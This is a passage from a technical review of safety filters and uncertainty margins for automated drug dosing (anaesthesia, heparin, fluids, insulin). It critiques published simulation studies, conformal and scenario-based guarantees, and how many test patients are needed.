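Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues simulated the start of anaesthesia in 500 virtual patients. The lowest BIS in any patient was 38 with the 45 models, 34 with a single average model, and 24 with a conventional feedback controller. The average patient did about equally well with 45 models or one, so the 45 models mainly helped unusual patients. However, the slowest patient took 9.7 minutes to reach the target range with 45 models and 7.7 with one. They left noisy measurements to later work and warned that noise could slow the choice of model.

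*Comparison of multiple Kalman filter and moving horizon estimator* found that, in recordings from real patients, parallel filters predicted the response during induction better than a method that fits the model to a recent window of data. *Online identification of pharmacodynamic parameters for closed-loop anesthesia with model predictive control* (Aubouin–Pairault, Fiacchini and Dang, 2024) extended the simulations to the maintenance of anaesthesia, with uncertainty in every part of the model.

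The 2023 controller has no stated probability and no tube. After choosing the best model, it does not use the other 44, even if several fit the readings almost as well and predict a deeper response to the next dose. A safety filter would need to keep those models and plan for the most sensitive of them, as the falsification method of Yousefi and colleagues does.

Heparin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding. Its half-life is usually 60 to 90 minutes but can be as short as 30 minutes or as long as two and a half hours. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (He and Mintz, 2023) describes an algorithm that generates scenarios for the patient's parameters and current drug level, and weights each by how well it explains the laboratory results so far. The algorithm then plans doses that keep clotting time in a safe range, and recalculates the weights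 after every result.

In a simulation of 25 patients, the best version kept clotting time in the therapeutic range for 87.7% of treatment, compared with 55.6% for dosing by body weight. The method's weights describe the individual patient. But the proof shows only that the doses become optimal as the number of observations grows without limit. The first day may supply only four to six test results, since clinicians usually test and adjust heparin every four to six hours.

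### Adapting a fluid controller during treatment

After heavy bleeding, patients need intravenous fluid to restore their blood pressure. Too little leaves their organs short of blood, while too much dilutes the blood and makes tissues swell. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Modeling and Stochastic Radial Basis Function Predictive Control* (Estiri and Mirinejad, 2026) presents a controller that aims for a mean arterial pressure of 80 mmHg and retrains its patient model every 30 minutes. The controller chooses the infusion itself rather than filtering doses proposed by a learned policy.

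The patient model is a set of neural networks trained on 14 sheep. One network compresses the last 20 pressure readings and infusion rates into a six-number state, another predicts how the state changes, and a third converts it into a predicted pressure with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The controller requires the pressure to stay above 60 mmHg with at least 95% probability at each step, which for normal errors means

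μ − 1.645·σ ≥ 60

If σ is 3 mmHg, the predicted mean must be at least 65. While the pressure is at its target of 80, the constraint has no effect unless σ exceeds 12. The plan covers 20 steps of six seconds, or two minutes.

Estiri and Mirinejad checked the model's predictions on two other sheep and on six recorded sessions with healthy volunteers. The errors were smaller for the volunteers, but the volunteers had lost at most 900 mL of blood under controlled conditions, so their blood pressure was probably easier to predict than a trauma patient's.

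They tested the controller only in simulation, with a separate neural network simulating the patient. They drew that network's weights at random once for each virtual patient. They ran four bleeding scenarios, each with one virtual patient. The patient bled for 15 minutes before a further 15-minute wait for treatment, and in the fourth scenario bleeding returned during treatment. The table compares their controller, which describes the infusion plan with ten smooth curves, with two controllers that choose each of the 20 planned infusion rates separately.

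| Scenario | Fall in pressure due to bleeding | Time below 60 mmHg: separate rates, no chance constraint | Separate rates, chance constraint | Smooth curves, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mmHg/min | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2 mmHg/min | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 mmHg/min | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.5 mmHg/min, later 4 | 64.2% | 24.7% | 0.1% |

In the fourth scenario, two controllers with the same patient model and the same 95% constraint spent 24.7% and 0.1% of the time below the limit. The constraint clearly helped, but on its own it fell well short of 95%. The smooth curves accounted for the rest of the improvement, perhaps because they made the problem easier to solve. They also increased fluid use from 2.7 to 3.3 litres. Each scenario had only one virtual patient, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the controller would fail across patients.

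The margin also does not measure uncertainty about the patient. Estiri and Mirinejad designed σ to represent randomness in the measurements, and put the variation between patients into the simulated patient, which the controller has no access to. Retraining changes the network that predicts the state but not the one that produces σ, so the predictions may become more or less accurate without the margin adjusting to match. The 95% refers to pressure readings around a prediction that is assumed to be correct, not to this patient or a group of similar patients. No test compared the controller with and without retraining, and there is no proof that a safe plan always exists.

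### Why safe dosing reveals little

In the running example, each hour of readings adds x²/0.25 to the precision, so a low drug level gives little information. If a cautious clinician keeps the level at 2 mg/L, six hours of readings raise the tightened limit only from 7.45 to 7.61. At that level, it would take about three days to get as much information as six hours at 7 mg/L would give.

Steady dosing is uninformative even at a higher level if more than one parameter is unknown. Suppose the effect of a dose also varies between patients, so that the level follows

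x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k)

A dose of 1.4 holds the level at 7 mg/L both in a patient with a = 0.8 and b = 1 and in a patient with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, who clears the drug half as fast and responds half as strongly. As long as the dose and level stay constant, no number of readings can distinguish these patients. If the pump stops, the level after three hours is 3.6 mg/L in the first and 5.1 mg/L in the second. The backup plan depends on this difference, which steady treatment does not reveal.

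Wahlquist, Gojak and Soltesz (2021) found the same problem with propofol in *Identifiability of pharmacological models for online individualization*. They simulated an hour of anaesthesia in a standard patient, with one large initial dose followed by a constant infusion. They set one of the model's eight parameters at a time to 100 times or one hundredth of its true value, then refitted the others to the BIS readings.

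For six of the eight parameters, the refitted model matched the readings almost perfectly. Wrong values for the steepness of the Hill curve and the rate constant of the effect site left visible errors, but even these parameters could be off by factors of 2 and 8, respectively, without being detected. Models that agreed during the first hour gave different predictions for the same infusion over the next two, mainly because the slowest process in the model has a time constant of nearly seven hours. The simulated conditions were also easier than real ones, with far less noise than the same group had measured with a real monitor, and no surgery or other drugs.

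Larger dose changes or a longer experiment would reveal more, but Wahlquist and colleagues point out that both raise ethical concerns about patient safety. Control engineers have studied this trade-off more generally. For example, the controller in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) chooses its inputs partly to learn about the system. For a drug, this could mean briefly reducing the infusion on purpose, which is safer than increasing it as long as the patient can tolerate less of the drug.

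These findings are consistent with the success of the 45 parallel models. That method estimates only three parameters and evaluates them on one minute of predictions. A model that predicts the next minute accurately can still be wrong about the next three hours, and a safety filter needs the longer prediction if its backup plan relies on the drug leaving the body.

Another response is to avoid estimating the full model. Raymond and colleagues plan changes in the infusion rate rather than the rate itself, so their controller does not need to calculate the steady dose, which depends on uncertain parameters. Across 1,000 virtual patients, the average BIS settled at its target, while a comparison controller that calculated the steady dose had a lasting error. But the lowest BIS averaged about 37 with either controller, below the usual band of 40 to 60. The method corrects an error after it appears,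 so a filter still needs a margin set beforehand.

### When a new model leaves no safe plan

The proof that the filter always has a plan reuses the previous plan, so it holds only while the model and the limits stay the same. If the filter updates the model, the old doses may lead to a different nominal state, and the tightened limits may change.

Suppose a typical patient's plan has risen to the tightened limit of 8.59 mg/L after 24 hours of readings. A blood test then shows that the kidneys are failing, so a clinician restores the original upper bound of 0.88. The tightened limit falls back to 7.45 mg/L, below the nominal level of 8.59, so the filter has no valid plan just when the patient needs one.

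*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that this cannot happen if each new set of possible parameters lies inside the previous one. Every dose that was safe for the larger set is also safe for the smaller one. *Set-membership identification* produces such sets when the noise has a known maximum. It discards any parameter value that could explain a reading only if the noise exceeded that maximum. In the running example, if noise cannot exceed 1 mg/L, a level of 7, a dose of 1.4 and a next reading of 6.2 mean that the retention factor is at most (6.2 − 1.4 + 1)/7, or about 0.83.

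In simulated obstacle avoidance, *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) reports that updating on the first measurement shrank the parameter set by 42%, enough for the controller to plan a path through a smaller gap.

Shrinking sets suit a patient whose parameters stay constant. If the kidneys fail, the true factor may move to a value that the filter has already discarded and can never restore. Normally distributed noise can also exclude the true value, because it has no maximum. If a filter computes a 95% region every hour and keeps only the values that lie in all of them, a single miss excludes the true value permanently. By the union bound, using regions of about 99.8% keeps the total risk over 24 updates to at most 5%.

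Other designs allow the model itself to change. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) adds a term to the proof to account for how each parameter update affects the old plan. In *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026), the new problem is not guaranteed in advance to have a solution after the controller updates its estimates, so the algorithm has a backup branch that returns to the previous step. A dosing filter could likewise follow its last valid plan, but that plan was safe according to the old model, which the new readings may give reason to doubt.

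### Margins from past forecast errors

*Conformal calibration* sets a margin without estimating any patient parameters. It takes any forecaster, however crude, and measures how wrong it has been. For low glucose, the procedure is:

1. Collect n cases that the forecaster was not trained on, and calculate a score for each: the forecast glucose minus the actual glucose. A large score means that glucose fell much lower than expected.
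2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, use the forecast minus q as the lower bound.

The actual glucose is then above the bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 cases and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. With 19 cases, q is the largest score, and with fewer, the method gives no finite margin.

The proof requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The errors don't have to be normally distributed and the forecaster doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor one leads to a wide margin.

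*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that the guarantee is marginal, so it may not hold for a particular calibration set. If 100 hospitals each collected 99 independent cases, their average coverage would be about 95%, but about five of them would have coverage below 91%.

The probability applies to new cases like those in the calibration data. In the running example, suppose 3% of the calibration patients are slow clearers and the filter forecasts the level an hour ahead from a reading of 9 mg/L. With plenty of data, the conformal margin is about 0.88 mg/L. The real level exceeds the forecast by more than this margin in 4% of cases for typical patients and 38% for slow clearers. The overall rate is still 5%, so this is the same population average that caused problems earlier.

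A filter could calibrate on the patient's own errors instead. After 19 hours near the same level, the margin would be the largest of 19 errors, which averages about 0.92 mg/L for a typical patient and 1.64 mg/L for a slow clearer. The 95% would then apply to this patient if the coming hours are like the past ones. That condition holds in the running example but often fails in real insulin treatment, because overnight errors are poor predictors of errors after a meal, and errors a few minutes apart are nearly the same. Changing the dosing policy also breaks exchangeability, since new doses lead to situations that the old ones did not.

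*Adaptive conformal inference* drops the assumption and adjusts α during use. With a target of 5%, it might lower α by 0.0095 after every miss, which widens the margin, and raise it by 0.0005 after every success. These changes cancel out when one forecast in 20 misses. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies this method to a safety filter, scoring each safety estimate by how much it exceeded the outcome. If misses become frequent enough, the filter stops relying on its safety estimate for the learned policy's action.

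The target applies to the long-run share of misses for the system in use, not to the probability that the next dose is safe. The margin widens only after a miss, which could already be an overdose. Insulin's slow action would delay the correction further.

### Searching for the largest dose that passes

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, combined a learned insulin policy with a conformal safety filter. This is one of the closest dosing studies to the full method, though it has no tube or terminal set. Every three minutes, the policy proposes a bolus of 0 to 3 units based on current glucose and its trend. The controller adds insulin for expected meals. A neural network then forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes for the proposed dose.

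The filter calculates two quantities from the forecast: W, an average that gives most weight to the nearest minutes, and S, the average slope from now to the end of the forecast. A dose passes if

P(W ≥ L and S ≥ −γ) ≥ 1 − α

where L is the lowest acceptable average and γ the fastest acceptable fall. The filter allows for forecast errors with conformal calibration. If the proposed dose fails, it searches by repeated halving. After a proposal of 3 units fails, it tests 1.5; if that passes, it tests 2.25, and so on. The result is the largest dose that passes, or zero if none does. Fixed rules then cap the insulin on board and reduce late-night doses.

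For one drug, the largest passing dose below the proposal is also the nearest, so this search is a projection. The search works only if every dose below a safe one is also safe according to the forecast. A neural network does not guarantee this, and it could even predict higher glucose after a larger dose if large doses in its training data usually came with meals.

The test can also miss a dangerous fall. Suppose the forecast at five-minute intervals is 110, 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 mg/dL, and each weight is half the one before. The weighted average is 101, although glucose ends at 60. Whether the slope check catches this depends on γ. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield, tested on unseen patients, that checks the lowest predicted glucose instead of the average. A 30-minute forecast also ends well before the insulin reaches its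 peak effect.

When glucose is high and rising, the controller skips the forecast test and limits doses only by the fixed rules. This avoids holding back insulin from a patient who needs it, but the policy is also likely to propose its largest doses at these times, and repeated corrections can accumulate.

Liu and colleagues simulated each virtual adult for 44 days and evaluated the last 14. The table shows averages for six adults.

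| Controller | Time in range | Below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basal rate and meal doses | 15.0% | 0% |
| Conventional feedback | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Learned policy with predictive control | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| Learned policy with conformal filter | 83.8% | 8.8% |

The filtered policy did better than the other automated controllers, but patients still spent 8.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, which is more than two hours a day and over twice the consensus target. The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9%, which matches the average of the three adults whose results the paper lists individually, not the average of all six.

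Liu and colleagues also trained the controller on two adults and tested it on a third. In the third adult, it kept glucose in range 88.9% of the time and below 70 for 3.8%. Conventional feedback in the same adult kept glucose in range 89.3% of the time and below 70 for 10.0%, so the controller reduced hypoglycaemia but did not increase time in range. The paper instead compares the controller's results with 75.1% and 24.8%, which are the conventional feedback figures for one of the training patients.

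The filter's probability applies, at best, to forecasts like those in the calibration data. Liu and colleagues do not report α or how often glucose stayed within the calibrated bounds, so readers cannot check whether it holds even for those forecasts. They also did not run the same policy without the filter, so the filter's own effect is unknown.

### Tubes from an ensemble of neural networks

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) built tubes from recorded data and used them to project a learned policy's actions. They trained five neural networks on 8,000 samples collected by a safe but conservative controller. Each network predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction.

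The filter calculates a tube for a proposed action with each of the five networks. It adds the predicted uncertainty at every step and carries earlier errors forward, much as in the linear case. It then chooses the action nearest to the proposed one for which all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful, but elsewhere their tubes spread apart, which rules out more actions. The terminal set starts with the states where the safe controller began, and grows to include states from which the filter has found a plan.

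Gronauer and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm and a drone. It allowed far fewer violations than most other safe-learning algorithms, though usually not zero. Adding a rough physical model with parameters 20% off cut violations by roughly another factor of ten, and eliminated them for the pendulum. For drugs, a population model could serve as the rough model.

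If the filter can't find a plan, it follows the previous one, and after repeated failures it replaces the strict limits with penalties. In most cases the filter failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case with the robot arm it failed in about 39%.

The tubes have no stated probability of containing the true state for any patient. As printed, each step adds an ellipsoid that extends only one standard deviation from its center, which would contain normal noise in the pendulum's two states 39% of the time. The safety argument assumes that the five networks together capture the real system. Agreement between them is weak evidence of this, because they are all trained on the same data. If clinicians had always given low doses to patients who clear the drug slowly, five networks trained on the records could agree on what a high dose would do to these patients and all be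 wrong.

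## Testing the guarantee on patients the model has not seen

Engineers have to test a system on patients who played no part in its design to find out whether it works for patients unlike those in its data. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested learned insulin policies this way in simulation. Most of the policies did clearly worse on new patients, and a safety filter recovered part of the lost performance.

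### Eight algorithms and one training patient

The benchmark uses a simulator based on UVA/Padova, with ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each appears in three versions, with type 1 diabetes and a pump, type 2 and a pump, or type 2 and no pump, which gives nine groups of ten. Every five minutes the policy recommends a bolus, a meal, both or neither. It does not control the background insulin. Its 14 inputs include the sensor reading, its trend, the insulin still active from earlier boluses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. A real controller would have the meal information only if the patient announced the meal.

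Kwon and colleagues trained each algorithm on one patient per group for five million steps, or about 48 years of simulated treatment. They then tested the policy on the group's other nine patients without retraining it. All eight algorithms are designed to maximize reward while keeping an expected cost, which mainly reflects dangerous glucose levels, below a limit. They differ in how they enforce the limit during training.

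| Algorithm | How it enforces the cost limit | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | solves a constrained problem at each update | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CUP | projects the updated policy | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| CPO | restricts each update | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
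| PPO-Lag | adjustable penalty | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | adjustable penalty | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | adjustable penalty | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | projects the updated policy | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

CUP and PCPO project the policy during training, not the doses it later proposes. PCPO did not learn to control even its training patients, so its small gain means little. The other seven methods lost an average of 10.4 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day.

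The fall may have occurred because the training patient in each group is easier to control than the other nine. To check this, Kwon and colleagues would have had to train policies on some of those nine and compare the results. The policies trained on one-day episodes and the tests lasted seven days, but errors building up over the week probably did not cause the fall, because the paper's appendix states that the training patients' results also cover seven days.

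The fall occurred even though the simulator already enforced some dose limits. It rejected any bolus when the sensor read below 70 mg/dL, required an hour between boluses and allowed at most eight a day.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter, which they call a shield. It leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts the probability of each action before the policy picks one:

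1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favours rescue carbohydrate and discourages insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield makes no forecast. In this band, small amounts of noise had made it recommend carbohydrate again and again.
3. If glucose is 80 or more, the shield takes the bolus sizes that the policy rates most likely and pairs each with every meal size. A neural network forecasts the next two hours of glucose for each pair.
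4. The shield penalises a pair if its forecast falls below 80 at any point or rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180.

The forecasting network combines several learned patterns of glucose change, with weights fitted to the patient's recent data. On unseen data, this fitting reduced the average forecast error by only 1% to 10%, depending on the group. Kwon and colleagues do not make clear which patients supplied the network's training data. If the test patients were among them, the shield used information about those patients that was not available to the policies.

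The gains depended on the type of diabetes:

| Group | Average gain in time in range, all eight algorithms (points) | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | 4.5 | −0.2 (CUP) | 8.1 (PPO-Lag) |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 | 2.0 (PCPO) | 14.2 (PPO-Lag) |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 | 0.7 (TRPO-Lag) | 11.8 (CRPO) |

For type 1, the average gain in the paper's text is 6.08 points, not 4.5. The average is 6.06 without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms whose time in range the shield did not improve, so the 6.08 figure probably excludes them. The gains of 13–14 points in the abstract for strong algorithms such as PPO-Lag and CPO come only from type 2 with a pump. In type 1, PPO-Lag gained 8.1 points and CPO gained 4.7.

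In these tests, patients followed every recommendation that the simulator accepted. When they followed only half of them, the average gain across all groups fell from 4.9 to 3.2 points. Both figures are slightly inflated because Kwon and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest time in range.

They also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it forces the patient to take carbohydrate. When glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks boluses. When glucose is above 250, it forces a correction bolus unless at least 2 units of insulin are still active. The next table shows the type 1 results, averaged over the seven algorithms that learned adequately.

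| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose rate | High-glucose rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| Fixed rules | 75.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Forecasts | 84.1% | 7.3% | 1.9% |

The forecasting shield gave the best overall control, but the fixed rules prevented far more low glucose. With the forecasting shield, every algorithm still had a low-glucose rate above 4%, the consensus limit for time below 70. The actual time below 70 may have been higher, because the three percentages in each row add up to less than 100 and the paper does not explain how it counts low and high events.

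### The theorem and the shield as built

The shield's theorem about low glucose assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast for a dose is never more than ε too high in the next two hours. If the shield permits only doses whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because, when the forecast is at most ε too high, the real level is at least (70 + ε) − ε = 70. Kwon and colleagues use ε = 10 mg/dL, which gives the threshold of 80.

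The implemented shield differs from the one in the theorem in several ways. Most importantly, it makes unsafe actions less likely but does not forbid them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an unsafe action's probability and then rescales all the probabilities. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of the action by 148. If the policy originally gave a dangerous bolus a 95% probability, it would still choose that bolus 11% of the time. Subtracting 15 would reduce this to about one time in 170,000.

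The shield also penalises every flagged action equally, which causes a problem when glucose is high. At 220 mg/dL, every forecast starts above the upper threshold, so the shield, as the paper describes it, flags every pair it checks. The equal penalties then cancel out, and a bolus that would cause severe hypoglycaemia within two hours is as likely, relative to the other checked boluses, as it was without the shield. The insulin filter of Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, has a similar gap by design, because it skips its forecast test when glucose is high and rising.

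The theorem does not apply between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because there is no forecast. The simulator rejects boluses below 70, so the unprotected range is 70 to 80. There, a policy can give insulin to a patient whose glucose is already falling, without any prediction of where the glucose level will end up.

The margin of 10 mg/dL also looks too small. Kwon and colleagues set it at roughly twice the network's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on held-out simulated days. In their test on unseen data, however, the average absolute error for type 1 diabetes was 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. If these errors are normally distributed around zero, the forecast at any one moment has about a 27% chance of being more than 10 mg/dL too high for an adult, and about a 40% chance for a child. The chance of this happening at some point in two hours is higher, so the theorem would guarantee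 safety with a probability of at most 73% for adults and 60% for children. The paper reports no value of α.

Even with an accurate α, the proof limits only how often the shield permits a dose *and* glucose then falls below 70, as a share of all cases. Among permitted doses, the rate of low glucose can be much higher. Suppose the forecast is too high by more than the margin in 5% of cases, and the shield permits a certain large bolus in only 10% of cases. Up to half of the permitted boluses could then lead to low glucose, because overly high forecasts cause the shield to permit dangerous doses.

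The shield also forecasts only two hours ahead, while the formula for insulin on board in an earlier section counts a dose as active for six hours. The shield has no terminal set to cover the remaining four. Its good results are therefore evidence that forecasting two hours ahead helps in this simulator, but they do not confirm the theorem.

### Three safety methods on 44 patient models

In *Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues compared three methods, none involving a learned policy, for keeping propofol within limits, using 44 patient models fitted to clinical data. Each method had to keep the infusion below 600 mL per hour, the drug level in the blood below 10 mg/L, the effect-site level between 1.5 and 8 mg/L, and the fall in blood pressure below 50%.

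- *Safety-preserving control* is the method of Yousefi and colleagues, with a gradual handover from the main controller to the safety controller near the edge of the safe set.
- An *explicit reference governor* leaves the main controller alone and changes its target. It moves the target towards the desired depth of anaesthesia only as fast as its predictions allow.
- *Model predictive control* plans the infusion itself, with the limits as constraints.

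All 44 patients stayed within the limits under each method, but the time to anaesthetise them varied widely.

| Method | Average induction time (minutes) | Longest induction time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference governor | 7.1 | 30.9 |
| Safety-preserving control | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| Model predictive control | 4.3 | 7.2 |

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues call an induction of more than 30 minutes clinically unacceptable. With the other two methods, some patients instead became anaesthetised and then drifted back towards waking when the limits restricted the infusion, which could delay surgery.

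The governor was slow because it was the only method with a margin for differences between patients. Its designers set a margin of 1.2 mg/L for both drug levels, which lowered the upper limit at the effect site from 8 to 6.8 mg/L. The other two methods needed no margin because the study treated the limits as known exactly. Drug levels came from a standard model, and the blood-pressure model had the same parameters for everyone in an age group. The 44 patients differed only in how deeply a given drug level anaesthetised them, so the study did not test whether the methods protect a patient with unusually sensitive blood pressure.

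In a further test, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues changed one patient's model to imitate slow clearance, then simulated surgical stimulation. This patient needed so little propofol that the predicted effect-site level fell to its lower limit, and the governor then set a target for deeper anaesthesia. When the stimulation began, this deeper target led the controller to give much more drug than it would have without a safety method. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues describe this as an overdose, but they also report that every method kept the patient within the limits. Both statements can be true because the limits applied to the level predicted by the standard model, which assumed normal clearance.

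Every method was also designed using the same 44 patients. The governor's margins came from the errors observed in these patients and in 1,000 further virtual patients per age group. The safe set for safety-preserving control came from the same 44 models. The designers also used all 44 to choose the predictive controller's settings so that, without the limits, it would respond much as the main controller did. The comparison between methods is still informative, but the perfect safety record is little evidence that the methods would be safe for a new patient.

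### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a designer tests a finished filter on n new patients chosen at random, and none of them fails. "Fails" needs a definition for each patient, such as spending more than 5% of hours above the limit. If a share p of the population would fail, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

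For large n, this is close to 3/n. The last column of the table gives the chance that the test includes nobody from a subgroup that makes up 3% of the population, like the slow clearers in the running example.

| Patients tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on share who fail | Chance of missing a 3% subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 76% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
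| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0 |

A method could therefore succeed in all nine unseen patients of one of Kwon's groups and still fail in more than a quarter of similar patients. Combining the nine groups would give 81 unseen patients, but this would help less than testing 81 independent patients, because they are 27 sets of parameters in three versions each. The type 2 versions are the type 1 patients with the same adjustments applied to everyone, such as 15% more body weight.

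If the guarantee fails for one of 300 test patients, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. Bringing it back to 1% requires testing 473 patients in total, with no further failures.

Longer tests do not make up for a small number of patients. Nine patients monitored every five minutes for a week produce 18,144 readings. If none is low, treating the readings as independent gives an upper bound of 0.017% on the rate of low readings. But readings from the same patient depend on the same parameters, and the proportion of patients who would fail could still be as high as 28%.

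In the running example, when every plan stays at 8.81 mg/L, typical patients exceed 10 mg/L in 2% of hours and slow clearers in 79%. About 42% of the variance between individual hours comes from differences between patients. As a result, observing nine patients indefinitely estimates the population's rate no more precisely than taking a single reading from each of 22 patients. After a week of observation, however, a designer can tell with near certainty whether a given patient is one of those who fail.

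A designer who has a distribution of patient parameters can simulate 3,000 patients instead of 30 with very little extra effort. The bound then applies to patients drawn from that distribution. If the distribution includes no patients who clear the drug slowly, simulating more patients will not show how the filter treats those who do.

### Margins tuned on sampled patients

The bounds above assume that the filter was final before the test. A designer who widens the margin until every test patient is safe has tuned the filter on those patients, so the result is no longer an independent test. The *scenario approach*, a method from control theory, gives a bound that accounts for this tuning.

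The designer draws N patients at random and chooses the least restrictive settings that keep all of them safe. If the settings consist of d numbers, the share of new patients who fail is at most ε, except with probability

β = the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients out of N. The formula gives the chance of finding fewer than d failing patients in a sample of N when the true share of failing patients is ε. It relies on only a few patients determining the result. With one margin, the patient who needs the widest margin determines it, and removing any other patient would not change the margin. With d settings, at most d patients determine the result.

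For d = 1, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N, which Calafiore also uses for his tube of recorded trajectories. The table shows how many patients it takes to be 95% confident that the guarantee fails for at most 5% of new patients.

| Numbers tuned | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 4 | 153 |
| 10 | 311 |

The reference governor for propofol has four separate margins, each equal to the largest error seen in any patient. If its designers had used only 44 randomly chosen patients, the bound on the share of new patients whose error exceeds a margin would be about 17%. With the 4,000 extra virtual patients, the bound is about 0.2%, but it applies only to patients like the virtual ones. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues drew the virtual patients' parameters from ranges that extended 10% beyond the largest deviation among the original 44, and the data don't show that real patients stay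 within those ranges.

The bound applies only to convex problems, in which any mixture of two safe settings is also safe. Tuning a single margin meets this condition if widening the margin never makes a patient less safe, but training a neural-network policy does not. Even if the bound applied to networks, it would require a very large sample, because even the small ones that Kwon and colleagues trained have more than 5,000 weights. One workable approach is to train the policy, freeze it, and then tune one or two margins on a fresh sample of patients. Conformal calibration is similar but uses forecast errors instead of whole patients.

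In the running example, slow clearers make up 3% of the population, so a sample of 59 patients has a 17% chance of containing none. The margin may then fail every slow clearer while the 5% bound still holds. Sampling 299 patients lowers the bound to 1%, which would rule out the margin failing all slow clearers with 95% confidence.

### What simulators leave out

Testing on more virtual patients cannot reveal a danger that the simulator does not model. Kwon and colleagues' simulator is detailed by the standards of the field, with exercise, a daily rhythm, drifting and missing sensor readings, and random errors of about 10% in meal size. But the error in delivered insulin is only 1%, so no test includes a blocked infusion tube that stops insulin altogether. The simulator also does not explicitly model infections or other drugs, both of which can change insulin needs for days.

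Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the shield's forecasts. They trained and tested the forecasting network on data from the same simulator, so it could learn the equations that generated the test data, which real patients do not follow exactly. Singh and colleagues' insulin controller suggests how much performance could drop under such a mismatch. It kept glucose in range all the time in the simple model for which its designers proved it safe, but 93.4% of the time in a more detailed one.

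Kwon and colleagues also modified the virtual patients that regulators had accepted. To make control harder, they doubled the speed at which type 1 patients absorb carbohydrate, lowered their sensitivity to insulin and reduced the volume through which glucose spreads. These changes make sense for a stress test, but they mean that a time in range of 85% in this benchmark is not a prediction for any real group of patients and is not comparable with results from the standard simulator.

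Patient behaviour is the hardest part to simulate. Kwon's simulated patients follow the recommendations or, in one extra test, ignore them at random. Real users may learn to distrust a pump after a bad night, enter a false meal to get more insulin, or stop checking a system that has worked well for months. A safety filter also changes this behaviour, because users have less reason to watch a policy that seldom causes visible harm.

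### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a simulator in place of animal tests for insulin algorithms, but not in place of clinical trials. The FDA states on its website that developers can learn a great deal from computer models, but that clinical studies are still needed to show whether an artificial pancreas works as intended and is safe in the real world.

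FDA's nonbinding guidance on closed-loop devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends that manufacturers analyse variation between patients, and within one patient over time, as hazards. The manufacturer should establish the range of this variation under normal and worst-case clinical conditions, for instance from the medical literature, and show that the device meets its specifications across that range. FDA also recommends testing the finished device with sensor noise, missing readings, pump failures and changes in the patient's other treatments.

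This is closer to a hard bound than to a chance constraint. In the running example, a manufacturer who followed it would test patients with a retention factor of 0.88 or 0.9 individually and find that a filter with a 95% population guarantee leaves them above the limit for most of the day.

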